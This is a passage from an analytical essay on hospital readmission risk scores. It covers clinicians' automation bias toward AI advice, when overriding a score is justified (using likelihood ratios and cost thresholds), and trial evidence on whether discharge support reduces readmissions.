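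The harm from wrong suggestions can be much larger. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The study had no unaided readings for comparison, so part of each gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions or differences between the scans.

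The same caution applies to a trial of doctors trained in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and for half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants chose to look at the recommendations.

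The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only three of their six cases contained errors, so if the other three were unaffected, the difference on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Because nobody in the trial worked without the language model, the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the help the other group got from correct advice, and the trial can't show how much was automation bias. The model, ChatGPT-4o, is old by now. Its age matters little for how people respond to planted errors, but newer models may make mistakes that are rarer or harder to notice.

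These results apply only partly to readmission. Clinicians might depend less on a readmission score than on a suggested diagnosis, because they can adopt a diagnosis whole, whereas the score is one number among many and following it usually means adding a phone call or a visit. But the score is also harder to check. A radiologist can look at the scan again, while a discharging doctor cannot verify a 30-day forecast that day. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify, so a readmission score might quite easily mislead a clinician who has no strong opinion of her own.

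### How staff use scores on the ward

In experiments, researchers show participants the advice, but staff on a ward may never look at it. Duke University Hospital introduced Epic's readmission score in November 2017, with red, yellow and green labels for high, medium and low risk. In *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with case managers, therapists and resident physicians, five to ten staff in each, to find out why use of the score had declined. Some staff still used it, but many did not know that it existed or what it could do.

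One explanation was that training had lapsed as staff left and COVID-19 took priority. Another was that the residents had seen no evidence that the score worked and wanted to know what went into it. One physician said that doctors have time only for scores that affect the decision they are making at that moment. Readmissions are also fairly rare, and the team that discharged a patient often isn't the one that treats her when she returns, so staff seldom find out whether the score was right. They see length of stay every day, and pressure to shorten it can conflict with preventing readmissions.

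The case managers' reason was that they had learned to recognise the patients the red label flagged. At first, the label had prompted them to ask a patient more questions, but after a while they no longer needed it because, as one put it, "now we know what we're looking for". This may be the best outcome the hospital could have hoped for with ordinary patients, but it could cause trouble with unusual ones. If case managers have learned to look for the same features as the model, their judgement is less independent of it, and their agreement with a score is weaker evidence that the score is right. At Parkland, where clinicians rated patients without seeing the score, combining their ratings with the score improved predictions. Ratings from staff who have seen red labels for years might add less, though nobody at Duke measured this.

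Sperber and colleagues also built a simulation of the hospital. Simulated staff kept using the score when they could notice a benefit from 3.5 avoided readmissions a month, but not when they needed 100 to notice one. The researchers assumed that acting on an alert prevents readmission and that no alert is false, so the simulation illustrates the staff's explanation but is not evidence that the score helps.

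Thai (2026) describes 27 interviews with nurses and doctors at Singapore General Hospital about CARES-ML, a model that predicts death within 30 days of surgery and a stay of more than 24 hours in intensive care. The hospital has used it routinely since 2023. Staff thought it promising for ambiguous cases but saw little benefit in routine ones, where its score only confirmed what they already knew. They also complained that its inputs were opaque and that it came without clear instructions on what to do.

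Asking for help with ambiguous cases is reasonable, but it assumes that the model is better at them. The Parkland readmission model also did worse on the patients whom clinicians found hard to judge. A clinician who consults the score only when she is unsure will therefore tend to use it where it performs worse than usual, though it may still help a little if she combines it with her own estimate.

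In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Provider Use*, Yang, Aphinyanaphongs and colleagues studied a score at NYU Langone Health that identified COVID-19 patients at low risk of serious deterioration within 96 hours, so that doctors could send them home or move them to less intensive care. In July 2020, they surveyed staff who had treated such patients. Only 38 of the 159 who answered the question had used the score. Users reported less uncertainty than non-users (1.92 compared with 2.34 on the survey's scale), but they were no more confident that their discharges were safe. Staff chose whether to use the score, so users may have been less uncertain to begin with.

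The team then interviewed ten doctors, five of whom had used the score. They said they formed their own judgement first and then compared it with the score. If a doctor thought a patient could go home and the score was red, she usually looked at the data again or went back to talk to the patient. If she thought the patient was not ready and the score was green, she tended to discount the score, often because she believed the model had missed something. Doctors may therefore have used the tool mainly to identify patients who should stay, although it was designed to find those who could leave.

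The medical students in the study with actors were similarly cautious. If clinicians treat readmission scores the same way, a score that is too high will lead to some extra checking, and one that is too low will do little harm if the clinician is already worried about the patient. The danger is a low score for a patient nobody is worried about. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a handful of interviews about another prediction and on doctors' memories of what they did, which may be unreliable. In the knee-scan study, some people who were sure they had not been misled had been.

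### Which remedies reduce over-reliance?

Some experimental evidence supports asking for the clinician's judgement before showing the score. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study that Orson Xu and colleagues published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI tool. Physicians were generally good at resisting wrong advice, but they deferred to it more when they saw it before forming their own view, especially if the advice came with a written explanation.

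The remedy adds only one question to the screen, but it is harder to apply when the software displays a score from the day of admission, as it does at Cleveland Clinic. By the time a nurse plans the discharge, she may have seen the red banner for four days. A hospital could ask for her rating at admission, or hide the score until she has entered one. She would then have a record of her own opinion, though she might cling to it even when the score is right. The dermatology result is only about deference, so a hospital would still need to find out whether decisions improve overall.

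Explanations have a weaker record. In the respiratory failure study, they did not significantly reduce the harm from biased predictions. In the dermatology study, they raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady. A fluent explanation can apparently make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who can't check it. A list of the facts behind a readmission score is more promising than a highlighted X-ray because a nurse can compare "no earlier admissions" with what the patient tells her, but researchers have not yet tested such lists with scores known to be wrong.

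Training was not enough to protect the physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The evidence that clinical experience helps is clearer. Experienced physicians in the dermatology study resisted wrong advice better than medical students did, and experienced radiologists lost less accuracy than beginners. Even so, the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made them too trusting. A readmission score that performs well on ordinary patients for months could have the same effect on clinicians on a ward.

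Of the remedies for over-reliance, requiring reasons for an override is the most likely to make it worse. In the discharge experiment by Cox and colleagues, participants followed good advice more when they had to give reasons for overriding it. They would presumably follow bad advice more too, because overriding it takes the same extra work. Avoiding that work doesn't fully explain the effect, because participants in that group also discharged patients about half a day earlier than those with records alone on days when the tool made no recommendation and nobody had to justify anything. The researchers suggest that the requirement made people study the tool's information more closely. For readmission support, a hospital could ask for a reason only when a clinician withholds help from a high-scoring patient, and let her add help for a low-scoring one without explanation. Nobody seems to have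 tested this in an experiment.

Warning physicians about the particular case worked better in one study. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and the average rating from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without this information (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

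This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the trial was randomised and measured performance when some of the advice was wrong. It doesn't show which part of the display helped, and a warning light is useful only if the system behind it can detect the error. Language models can recognise a planted medical error from general knowledge, but three readmission models given the same faulty record would all use the false zero for the woman visiting Ohio, so the display would show a green light for her.

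Software can also withhold the advice most likely to mislead. The knee-scan researchers estimated that this would have prevented 41.7 percent of the misled readings, assuming clinicians went back to the answers they gave without help. The later trial in respiratory failure gives reason to doubt that assumption, since clinicians missed more treatments when the software withheld a prediction than when they had no AI at all.

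The NYU doctors wanted to learn what happened to patients after discharge. This feedback might correct doctors who always ignore the score, by showing them how often it was right, and doctors who always follow it, by showing them where it fails. But it would work slowly for rare patients, since a doctor who discharges one adult with a congenital heart defect a year would need decades to learn how well the score works for them. Feedback also did not help the clinicians in the study of psychiatric readmission.

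### Reliance on scores for unusual patients

No study appears to have measured how much clinicians rely on readmission scores for patients known to be unusual. The St. Francis and Mayo studies measured how people respond to a score but did not vary whether the score suited the patient. The diagnostic experiments varied whether the advice was right, but the errors were either planted or ordinary mistakes, and clinicians saw them often. Even in the knee-scan study, about one diagnosis in 11 was wrong. By contrast, if 2 percent of discharged patients are unusual, a nurse who arranges ten discharges a week will see one about every five weeks, among many patients whose scores seem fine to her.

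A nurse's response probably depends on whether she sees or hears something that contradicts the score. If she has just heard that the widower's wife died, she has a specific reason to think a low score is wrong, and the NYU interviews suggest that clinicians discount reassuring scores when they have such a reason. For the woman visiting Ohio, the nurse sees the same empty history that made the model's score wrong, so she has no reason to disagree with it unless she asks about other hospitals.

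## When is a clinician justified in overriding the score?

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, so a formula based on his past habits puts his chance of going this Friday at 90 percent. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula and put the chance close to zero.

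In a 1957 article, Meehl explained why a broken leg is such a good reason to override a prediction. Anyone can check that the leg is broken, and a broken leg keeps nearly everybody at home, whatever else is true of them. Nobody needs a disputed theory to see why. Reasons for overriding a readmission score are seldom this good. A nurse can confirm that the widower's wife has died, but her death may not lead to his readmission, because some widowers learn to manage their own tablets and others have a daughter who takes over.

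### The argument that people see too many exceptions

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl made the example part of a warning in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). Together with the closing passage of Meehl's book, their argument runs as follows:

1. A formula can use only its inputs, and a clinician may know some other fact that makes its estimate wrong.
2. When she does, she should depart from the formula.
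3. Clinicians who are free to depart do so whenever a patient seems exceptional, and patients seem exceptional far more often than they are.
4. Departures that make predictions worse therefore outnumber those that improve them.
5. So a clinician should follow the formula unless her reason is as plain as a broken leg, or her record shows that her departures help.

Nearly everyone agrees that a clinician should act on a real exception, but they disagree about whether clinicians can tell real exceptions from apparent ones. Meehl would always give the actuary "the final word" by counting how often clinicians are right when they say a patient is different, and ignoring them if the formula does better.

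Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, summarises two large reviews of studies comparing clinicians with formulas. In 2000, Grove and colleagues examined 136 predictions. The formula was more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46 percent of them, the two were close in 48 percent, and clinicians were clearly better in under 6 percent. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that the formula did better in 52 percent of 48 predictions and the clinician did better in 10 percent.

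These tallies are strong evidence that formulas combine facts better than people do. They are weaker evidence about overrides, because they compare clinicians with formulas, whereas an override is a clinician correcting a formula in a few chosen cases. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl also cited experiments in which clinicians who saw the formula's output and could depart from it still predicted less accurately than the formula alone.

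### Why the formula wins on average

Recht argues that the formula's victory follows almost automatically from the way researchers keep score. Take all the patients whose recorded data are identical, and let q be the share of them who return. If someone predicts a risk of p for each of them, the average squared error (the Brier score) is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the first is zero only when p equals q. The best prediction is therefore the group's readmission rate, and a clinician who has only the same data as the model can match that prediction but not improve on it. She loses accuracy whenever she gives two identical records different predictions.

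That proof doesn't cover a clinician who knows a fact that isn't in the record. Suppose 1,000 patients all score 12 percent, and the score is correct on average, so 120 return. Of those who return, 8 percent have lost the person who managed their medicines, compared with 2 percent of the rest. That makes about 27 patients who have lost this person, and about 10 of them return, a rate of 35 percent. A clinician who knows which patients they are can predict better than any rule that uses the record alone.

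Her knowledge barely improves average accuracy, though. If she gives those 27 patients a risk of 35 percent and everyone else about 11 percent, the Brier score improves only from 0.106 to 0.104. A hospital that judged her by average accuracy could easily conclude that she adds nothing, even though she was right to nearly triple the estimated risk for those patients.

### The case for the clinician

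Readmission models fall far short of the ideal rule in that proof. Recht points out that medical risk formulas can stay unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years. Readmission models are also only modestly accurate to begin with, and LACE did no better than senior doctors in *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions*. But a model's weakness is not a reason to override it for a particular patient, because the clinician needs a better estimate to replace it, and her unaided one is usually no better.

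A more persuasive objection is that staff learn things that no record contains. The best evidence that they use such knowledge well comes from university advising. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied five advisers at Georgia State University who held 5,269 meetings with students, using software that predicted academic risk. They tested whether the advisers' choice of help was still related to students' later grades and persistence after accounting for the data an algorithm could have used. It was for five kinds of help, and the researchers estimate that the advisers plausibly used knowledge from outside that data to target two in three of their interventions. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans.

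Passing the test does not prove expertise, and Schechtman and colleagues show that no data of this kind can. The same pattern could arise if the help worked for whoever received it. Still, the advisers had spoken to the students, as a discharge nurse has spoken to her patient, whereas most of the experiments behind Meehl's conclusion gave clinicians little chance to learn anything new.

In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, the agency gave its algorithm only families' past history and left current concerns to the workers. The workers and the algorithm complemented each other, and the paper suggests that this division of information may have helped. A clinician needs to have seen a list of her model's inputs to know, as these workers could, what information she has that the model lacks.

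Some critics object to applying group rates to individuals at all. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that even if 80 percent of a group reoffend, each member either certainly will or certainly won't, depending on his own life. In 1952, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this sort of objection by arguing that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from their earlier patients either.

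Hill's reply is convincing. A doctor's duty is to the patient in front of her, but she still needs to estimate his risk, and if she knows nothing beyond the record, the rate among similar patients is the best estimate she has. Her duty gives her a reason to find out more, for example by asking who will be at home, but it doesn't make a hunch more accurate.

### A test for an override

Both sides can accept an override that rests on a specific fact if that fact is missing from the model's inputs, is strongly related to readmission, and moves the patient's risk across the threshold for support.

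To apply the first condition, the clinician has to know which inputs the model uses. Cleveland Clinic's model includes the number of medicines, the patient's destination after discharge and any language barrier, so none of these is a reason to raise the score. A doctor may be right to add support for a patient because they take fourteen drugs, but the score already reflects that number.

An input can also be present but wrong, like the false zero for the woman visiting Ohio. The remedy is to correct the record and recalculate the score, which leaves the nurse nothing to override. The simple formula used earlier, in which each past admission adds 0.3 to the log-odds, gives her a risk of 12 percent with zero admissions and 31 percent with the true figure of four.

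### How strong the fact must be

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a fact bears on readmission. It is the share of returning patients who have the fact, divided by the share of non-returning patients who have it. The clinician converts the score to odds, multiplies and converts back:

Odds = risk / (1 − risk)

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

New risk = new odds / (1 + new odds)

Suppose a hospital offers home visits to patients with a risk of 25 percent or more, and the widower scores 12 percent. His odds are 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. If the loss of his wife's help has a likelihood ratio of 4, the new odds are 0.545 and his risk is 35 percent, so the nurse should arrange the visits. If the ratio is only 1.5, the new odds are 0.205 and his risk is 17 percent, which is still too low to justify an override.

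Dividing the odds at the threshold by the odds at the score gives the ratio that a fact needs.

| Score | Likelihood ratio needed to cross 25 percent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 or more |
| 12% | 2.4 or more |
| 20% | 1.3 or more |
| 30% | below 0.78 |
| 40% | below 0.50 |
| 60% | below 0.22 |

Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for a fact like the death of the widower's wife, so the nurse has to guess, but she can compare her guess with published ratios for recorded facts. Among the pneumonia patients described earlier, a previous inpatient stay on record had a ratio of 2.4, and Cleveland's red banner has a ratio of about 5.3. A ratio of 4 is therefore a bold claim, because it makes the wife's death a much stronger sign than a previous stay was in that study, and nearly as strong as the banner.

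The nurse can be somewhat unsure of her estimate and still be justified in overriding the widower's score, because any ratio above 2.4 would take him over the threshold. If she thinks 4 is likely but 2 is quite possible, she should ask more questions before deciding. He may tell her that he has no idea which tablets to take in the morning, or that the pharmacy already delivers them sorted by day.

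### A general impression without a specific fact

Clinicians often feel that a patient is at high or low risk without being able to say why. The Parkland study makes it possible to put a number on that feeling. Nguyen and colleagues report a likelihood ratio of 2.1 for a clinician's "high risk" rating. The published sensitivity and specificity imply 0.71 for a "low risk" rating:

(1 − 0.439) / 0.790 = 0.71

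A clinician's "high risk" impression raises a score of 12 percent to 22 percent, which is still below the 25 percent threshold. A "low risk" impression lowers a score of 30 percent to 23 percent, just below the threshold, but a slightly weaker impression would have left the patient above it.

With these ratios, an impression can change the decision only for patients who score between about 14 and 32 percent. In the example of 1,000 discharges and a model with an AUC of 0.70, about 440 still fall in this range. If clinicians overrode the score whenever their impression pointed the other way, they would make exceptions constantly, many of them over differences of a few points.

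Clinicians' impressions do contain information, since adding them to the score improved predictions at Parkland. But that improvement came from a regression that gave every rating a fixed weight. A hospital that wants to use impressions should probably collect a rating for every patient and add it to the model. It should probably keep overrides for facts that someone can name.

### Counting a fact twice

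Multiplying the odds of readmission by a fact's likelihood ratio is correct only if the ratio holds among patients with the same score. A ratio estimated from patients in general can be used if the fact is independent of the model's inputs, both among patients who were readmitted and among those who weren't. Many social facts don't meet this condition because the patient's record already reflects part of their effect.

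Suppose homelessness has a likelihood ratio of 4 among all patients, and the model already doubles the odds because of emergency visits and other recorded consequences of homelessness. Knowing that the patient is homeless then only doubles the odds again. This raises a score of 12 percent to 21 percent rather than 35, and the override is no longer justified.

Two facts that the clinician supplies herself can also overlap. Say the nurse notes that the widower has lost his wife and has been missing doses, and gives each fact a ratio of 3. Multiplying by both raises his risk from 12 percent to 55 percent. If he misses doses only because his wife has died, the second fact may add almost nothing, and his risk is nearer 29 percent. The override is still justified, but 55 percent would rank him above patients who are more likely to return.

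A nurse's impression may also depend on the score itself. If she saw the red banner before judging the patient to be at high risk, she may be counting the score twice, which is a mild form of automation bias.

### Adding support and withholding it

An upward override risks wasting some support, while a downward override risks leaving out someone who would have benefited. To compare the two, let C be the cost of the support, B the cost of a readmission, and e the share of readmissions that the support prevents. Support is worth its cost when the patient's risk exceeds

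C / (e × B)

*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* assumes that support prevents 10 percent of readmissions, and cites a meta-analysis that found an average reduction of 18 percent. If support prevents 10 percent and a readmission costs $15,200, the average cited earlier, home visits at $380 a patient would be worthwhile for patients whose risk of readmission is above 25 percent. A $30 phone call that prevented only 2 percent of readmissions would be worthwhile above a risk of about 10 percent. Including the burden of a readmission on the patient would lower both thresholds.

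A needless set of visits wastes $380. Withholding visits from someone who is certain to return loses $1,520 in expected savings and saves $380, for a net loss of $1,140, three times as much. The calculation that produced the 25 percent threshold already includes this difference. A hospital that set its threshold this way and also demanded stronger evidence for downward overrides, purely because missed patients are costly, would count the difference twice.

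Most hospitals probably don't set thresholds this way. Cleveland Clinic's threshold of 40 partly reflects how many patients its staff can help. If visits are worth their cost for patients whose risk is above 25 percent, and a place is free, a patient who scores 30 should have it, and the clinician needs no special fact to justify the override. A patient who scores 42 should lose her visits only if a fact about her lowers her risk below 25 percent, which requires a likelihood ratio under 0.46. Upward and downward overrides have different standards because the hospital's threshold is higher than the risk at which visits become worth their cost.

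Reassuring facts are also usually weaker evidence than alarming ones, because one new problem may be enough to bring a patient back, while solving one problem leaves the other reasons he might return. Among the Duke patients on home antibiotics, a side effect of the drug caused 17 of the 94 returns. If a doctor could have guaranteed no side effects, and nothing else had brought those 17 patients back, the risk would have fallen only from 20 to 16 percent, a likelihood ratio of 0.78.

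The Parkland counts point the same way. They give separate ratios for patients whom the model had labelled low and high risk.

| Model's label | Clinician's rating | Share of returning patients with this rating | Share of the others with this rating | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 23 of 61 (38%) | 53 of 458 (12%) | 3.3 |
| High | Low | 100 of 185 (54%) | 335 of 478 (70%) | 0.77 |

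A clinician's worry about a patient the model rated low-risk had a likelihood ratio of 3.3, compared with 2.1 overall. That would raise a score of 12 percent to 31 percent, enough for an upward override. A clinician's reassurance about a high-risk patient would lower a score of 30 percent only to 25 percent. The ratio of 3.3 is uncertain, with an interval from about 2.2 to 4.9 even before allowing for inconsistencies in the published figures. Part of it may also reflect the score, since clinicians may have worried most about patients at the top of the model's low-risk group. Still, this is the best readmission evidence for taking unexplained worry more seriously than unexplained confidence.

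### When places are limited

Steventon and Billings (2017) note that many of the most effective programmes for reducing readmissions are expensive because they combine several measures and several kinds of staff. Hospitals therefore ration them. When a programme is full, overriding a score upward to give one patient a place means another patient loses one, so the clinician should compare her patient with that other patient instead of with a fixed threshold.

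If the last patient to get a place has a risk of 40 percent, the widower's 35 percent is not enough, and the fact about his wife would need a likelihood ratio of 4.9 to justify giving him a place. Downward overrides also become more valuable, because cancelling visits for a woman who is going to a nursing facility frees a place for someone who needs it more. There is then little reason to hold upward overrides to a lower standard than downward ones.

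Risk alone is also a poor guide to who should get the last place. Suppose visits from a pharmacist who sorts his tablets would cut the widower's risk from 35 percent to about 25 percent, while the same visits would cut the risk of a patient with advanced heart failure from 42 percent to 38 percent. The widower would benefit more than twice as much, so a nurse could accept both scores and still have a good reason to override the ranking and give him the place. Her reason depends, however, on a guess about what the pharmacist can achieve.

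If a hospital asks clinicians to review only the high-risk list, they are unlikely to override a low score. *Using routine inpatient data to identify patients at risk of hospital readmission* points out that such reviews should reduce false positives, but that finding missed patients still depends on a clinician's unprompted judgement. At Cleveland's threshold, most of the patients who return are not on the list. A short question about every discharged patient, such as whether anyone knows of a problem that isn't in the record, could help staff find a few of the patients the list misses.

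### What a flag should change

Because a flag doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low, it should only make the clinician rely less on the score and more on whatever else she knows. One way to do this is to move the score part of the way towards the usual rate for patients of that kind:

New log-odds = w × (log-odds of the score) + (1 − w) × (log-odds of the usual rate)

The weight w is 1 if the score deserves full trust and 0 if it deserves none. Suppose the young man with the heart defect scores 30 percent. At Cleveland Clinic, patients with congenital anomalies returned after 10 percent of discharges, and the score hardly distinguished between them. With a weight of 0.5, his estimated risk becomes 18 percent, and with a weight of 0 it becomes 10 percent. He falls below the threshold because the hospital knows how often such patients return, and the flag alone would not justify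 moving him there.

If the clinician knows nothing about similar patients, she can only move the score towards the hospital's overall rate, which usually changes it little. With an overall rate of 17 percent and a weight of 0.5 on the score, a flagged score of 12 percent becomes 14.5 percent. Reversing the recommendation for every flagged patient would be a serious mistake. Most flags are likely to be false, so the weight on the score should stay close to 1 when a flag is unexplained. A hospital could estimate this weight from how strongly past flagged patients' outcomes followed their scores.

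A flag is most useful as a prompt to look for an error in the record or a fact that would justify an override.

### What happens when clinicians disagree with a model

Clinicians can disagree with a readmission model about a sizable share of patients. Flaks-Manov (2021), in *Identification of patients at risk for 30-day readmission*, used nurses' and doctors' ratings of 371 older patients at three Israeli hospitals to build decision trees that re-sorted patients a model had already scored. The trees built on nurses' ratings and those built on doctors' ratings each moved 27 percent of the model's high-risk patients to a lower risk group. The nurses' trees moved 22 percent of the other patients to a higher risk group, and the doctors' trees moved 9 percent.

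If decisive unrecorded facts are rare, most of these patients can't have had one. Flaks-Manov concludes that combining ratings with the model improves prediction, especially when the ratings come from nurses. The trees' reported accuracies, from 0.73 to 0.80, don't show whether patients who were moved up returned more often than those who were left where they were. An upward override is justified only if they did.

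The largest set of recorded disagreements between doctors and a model concerns death, not readmission. BJC HealthCare, a health system based in St. Louis, alerts hospital doctors when a model predicts that an inpatient has a high risk of dying, so that they can discuss the patient's wishes for care. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,830 alerts from December 2020 to December 2024 that doctors had responded to. The doctors disagreed with 15.7 percent of them. The alerts covered patients who scored 25 percent or more, and the researchers compared keeping only the patients whose doctors agreed with the alert to keeping only those who scored at least 50 percent.

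Both methods predicted death within 30 days poorly, with AUCs of about 0.55 to 0.57. Keeping the patients whose doctors agreed identified more of those who died but was less accurate overall. Saleska and colleagues conclude that the doctors' judgement did not meaningfully improve prediction.

That conclusion is fair for the group as a whole, but the low AUC doesn't show that the disagreements were worthless. For a yes-or-no prediction, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it stays low if doctors rarely disagree, even when their reasons are good. Suppose 30 percent of the 1,830 patients died and the AUC was 0.56.

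| Doctor's response | Patients | Died within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1,543 | 509 (33%) |
| Disagreed | 287 | 40 (14%) |

In this example, a disagreement more than halves the odds of death, multiplying them by between about 0.24 and 0.49 for AUCs from 0.55 to 0.57 and death rates from 20 to 40 percent. That would justify many downward overrides if the doctors had information the model lacked.

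Doctors who disagreed with a mortality model's score may often have added no information to it. They disagreed more about younger and less severely ill patients, and such a model almost certainly uses age and some measure of severity. If so, many disagreements were with lower scores, for reasons the scores already reflected. Doctors also disagreed more about patients with COVID-19, where they could have had better grounds because treatment and survival changed quickly during those years. Comparing patients with the same score would show how much the doctors added.

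The study provides no evidence about upward overrides, because every patient had already triggered an alert. Patients whose doctors agreed with the alert were much more likely than those whose doctors disagreed to have a documented discussion of their wishes, a palliative care referral or a change in their resuscitation instructions.

Agreement can be just as hard to interpret. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* (Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot study at an Indiana hospital in which doctors were asked about 42 patients whom a model had identified as at risk of dying within 30 days. The doctors agreed with every alert, yet they rated 17 of the 42 patients as at only mild risk. A doctor who clicks "agree" may mean only that the patient could die, which is true of almost anyone in hospital.

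Better causal evidence comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate that overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better, apparently because they made good use of facts that it lacked.

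## Does acting on the score change what happens to patients?

A wrong readmission score can harm a patient only if people act on it, for example by withholding care or sending the patient home too soon. Suppose the young man with the heart defect has a true risk of 30 percent but the model gives him 10 percent, so nobody offers him home visits. If the visits would have prevented one in five readmissions among patients like him, the error leaves his risk 6 percentage points higher than it would have been with the visits. If the visits would not have prevented any, the error does not change his risk.

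The danger of a wrong score therefore depends on how well the support works, and the evidence that it works is weak. A randomised trial in Switzerland found no benefit. Studies in Texas and Wisconsin found fewer readmissions, but neither assigned patients at random, and some of the Wisconsin figures contradict each other.

### The Swiss randomised trial

Donzé, John and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk*, tested a discharge programme at four Swiss teaching hospitals. They enrolled 1,386 medical patients with a simplified HOSPITAL score of at least 4 and randomly assigned half to the programme. A nurse checked each patient's medicines, spent 15 minutes explaining their main illnesses, planned a visit to their own doctor within a week, and phoned them around days 3 and 14. The other half received usual care.

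Within 30 days, 21.0 percent of the supported patients had an unplanned readmission or died, compared with 19.3 percent of the others. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 2.5 points lower with support to 5.9 points higher. The researchers had planned for a 25 percent reduction, or almost 5 points, which the result makes very unlikely, though a small benefit is still possible. Nurses reached most of the supported patients by phone, and 98 percent had their medicines checked, so poor delivery doesn't explain the result.

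More of the supported patients died, 32 compared with 18. This was one of many secondary results, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out nursing home residents, who were more common in the supported group. Chance or that imbalance is a more likely explanation than harm from a few conversations with a nurse. But the programme also seemed to raise the combined risk of readmission or death among nursing home residents and among patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Although subgroup results like these are often false, they are a reason not to assume that unnecessary support is harmless.

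Everyone in the trial had a high score, so it tested the support rather than the score, and it can't show whether the same programme would have done more for patients with lower scores. Donzé and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial that used LACE to choose high-risk patients and also found no effect on readmission or death.

### Heart failure patients in Texas

I.M. Matters' *EMR-based risk stratification plus increased support for highest-risk patients improves readmission rates* (2013) describes a more encouraging study, by Amarasingham and colleagues at a Texas teaching hospital. Software scored heart failure patients every day, and staff gave intensive support to the quarter at highest risk. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 26.2 percent of 834 patients in the year before the program to 21.2 percent of 913 patients in the year after it began.

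Over the same period, the readmission rate for patients with pneumonia or a heart attack went from 15.5 to 16.7 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. These patients were a comparison group outside the programme. Their result makes it less likely that a general improvement at the hospital explains the fall in heart failure readmissions, but it doesn't show that support fails in pneumonia. The two changes differ by 6.2 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 12.

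The effect looks too large for the support alone. A fall of 5 points among 913 patients is about 45 readmissions, and only about 228 patients had intensive support. Even if 45 percent of those 228 would otherwise have returned, the support would have had to prevent more than two in five of their readmissions to account for the whole fall. *Electronic Health Record Interventions to Reduce Risk of Hospital Readmissions*, a 2025 review of 116 randomised trials, found a 17 percent lower risk of readmission within 30 days. It covers record-based interventions in general, not risk scores in particular. Other changes in heart failure care in Texas may have contributed, and a comparison with pneumonia patients would not reveal them.

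### A commercial tool in La Crosse, Wisconsin

From November 2018 to April 2019, a Mayo Clinic hospital in La Crosse used a tool from the company Jvion that scored patients and recommended actions, such as a referral to a dietician. Staff put a purple dot beside each high-risk patient's name on the ward whiteboard and discussed the recommendations at a daily meeting. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues, 2020) compared these six months with the same months a year earlier.

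Readmissions at the La Crosse hospital fell from 11.4 to 8.1 percent, while at three similar hospitals they fell from 9.3 to 8.8 percent. La Crosse's drop was 2.8 points larger, which is about a quarter of its original rate. But the published rates for high-risk and low-risk patients don't fit that result.

| | Year before | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who returned | 43% | 34% |
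| Low-risk patients who returned | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| All patients who returned | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| Share at high risk that these rates imply | 17% | 7% |

The tool labelled 611 of 2,460 patients high risk, or 25 percent. At the published rates for each group, about 13 percent of all patients would have been readmitted, more than in the year before. The overall rate of 8.1 percent may include patients the tool never assessed. If 17 percent of patients had been at high risk in both years, the overall rate would have fallen only to 10.8 percent, about the same drop as at the comparison hospitals.

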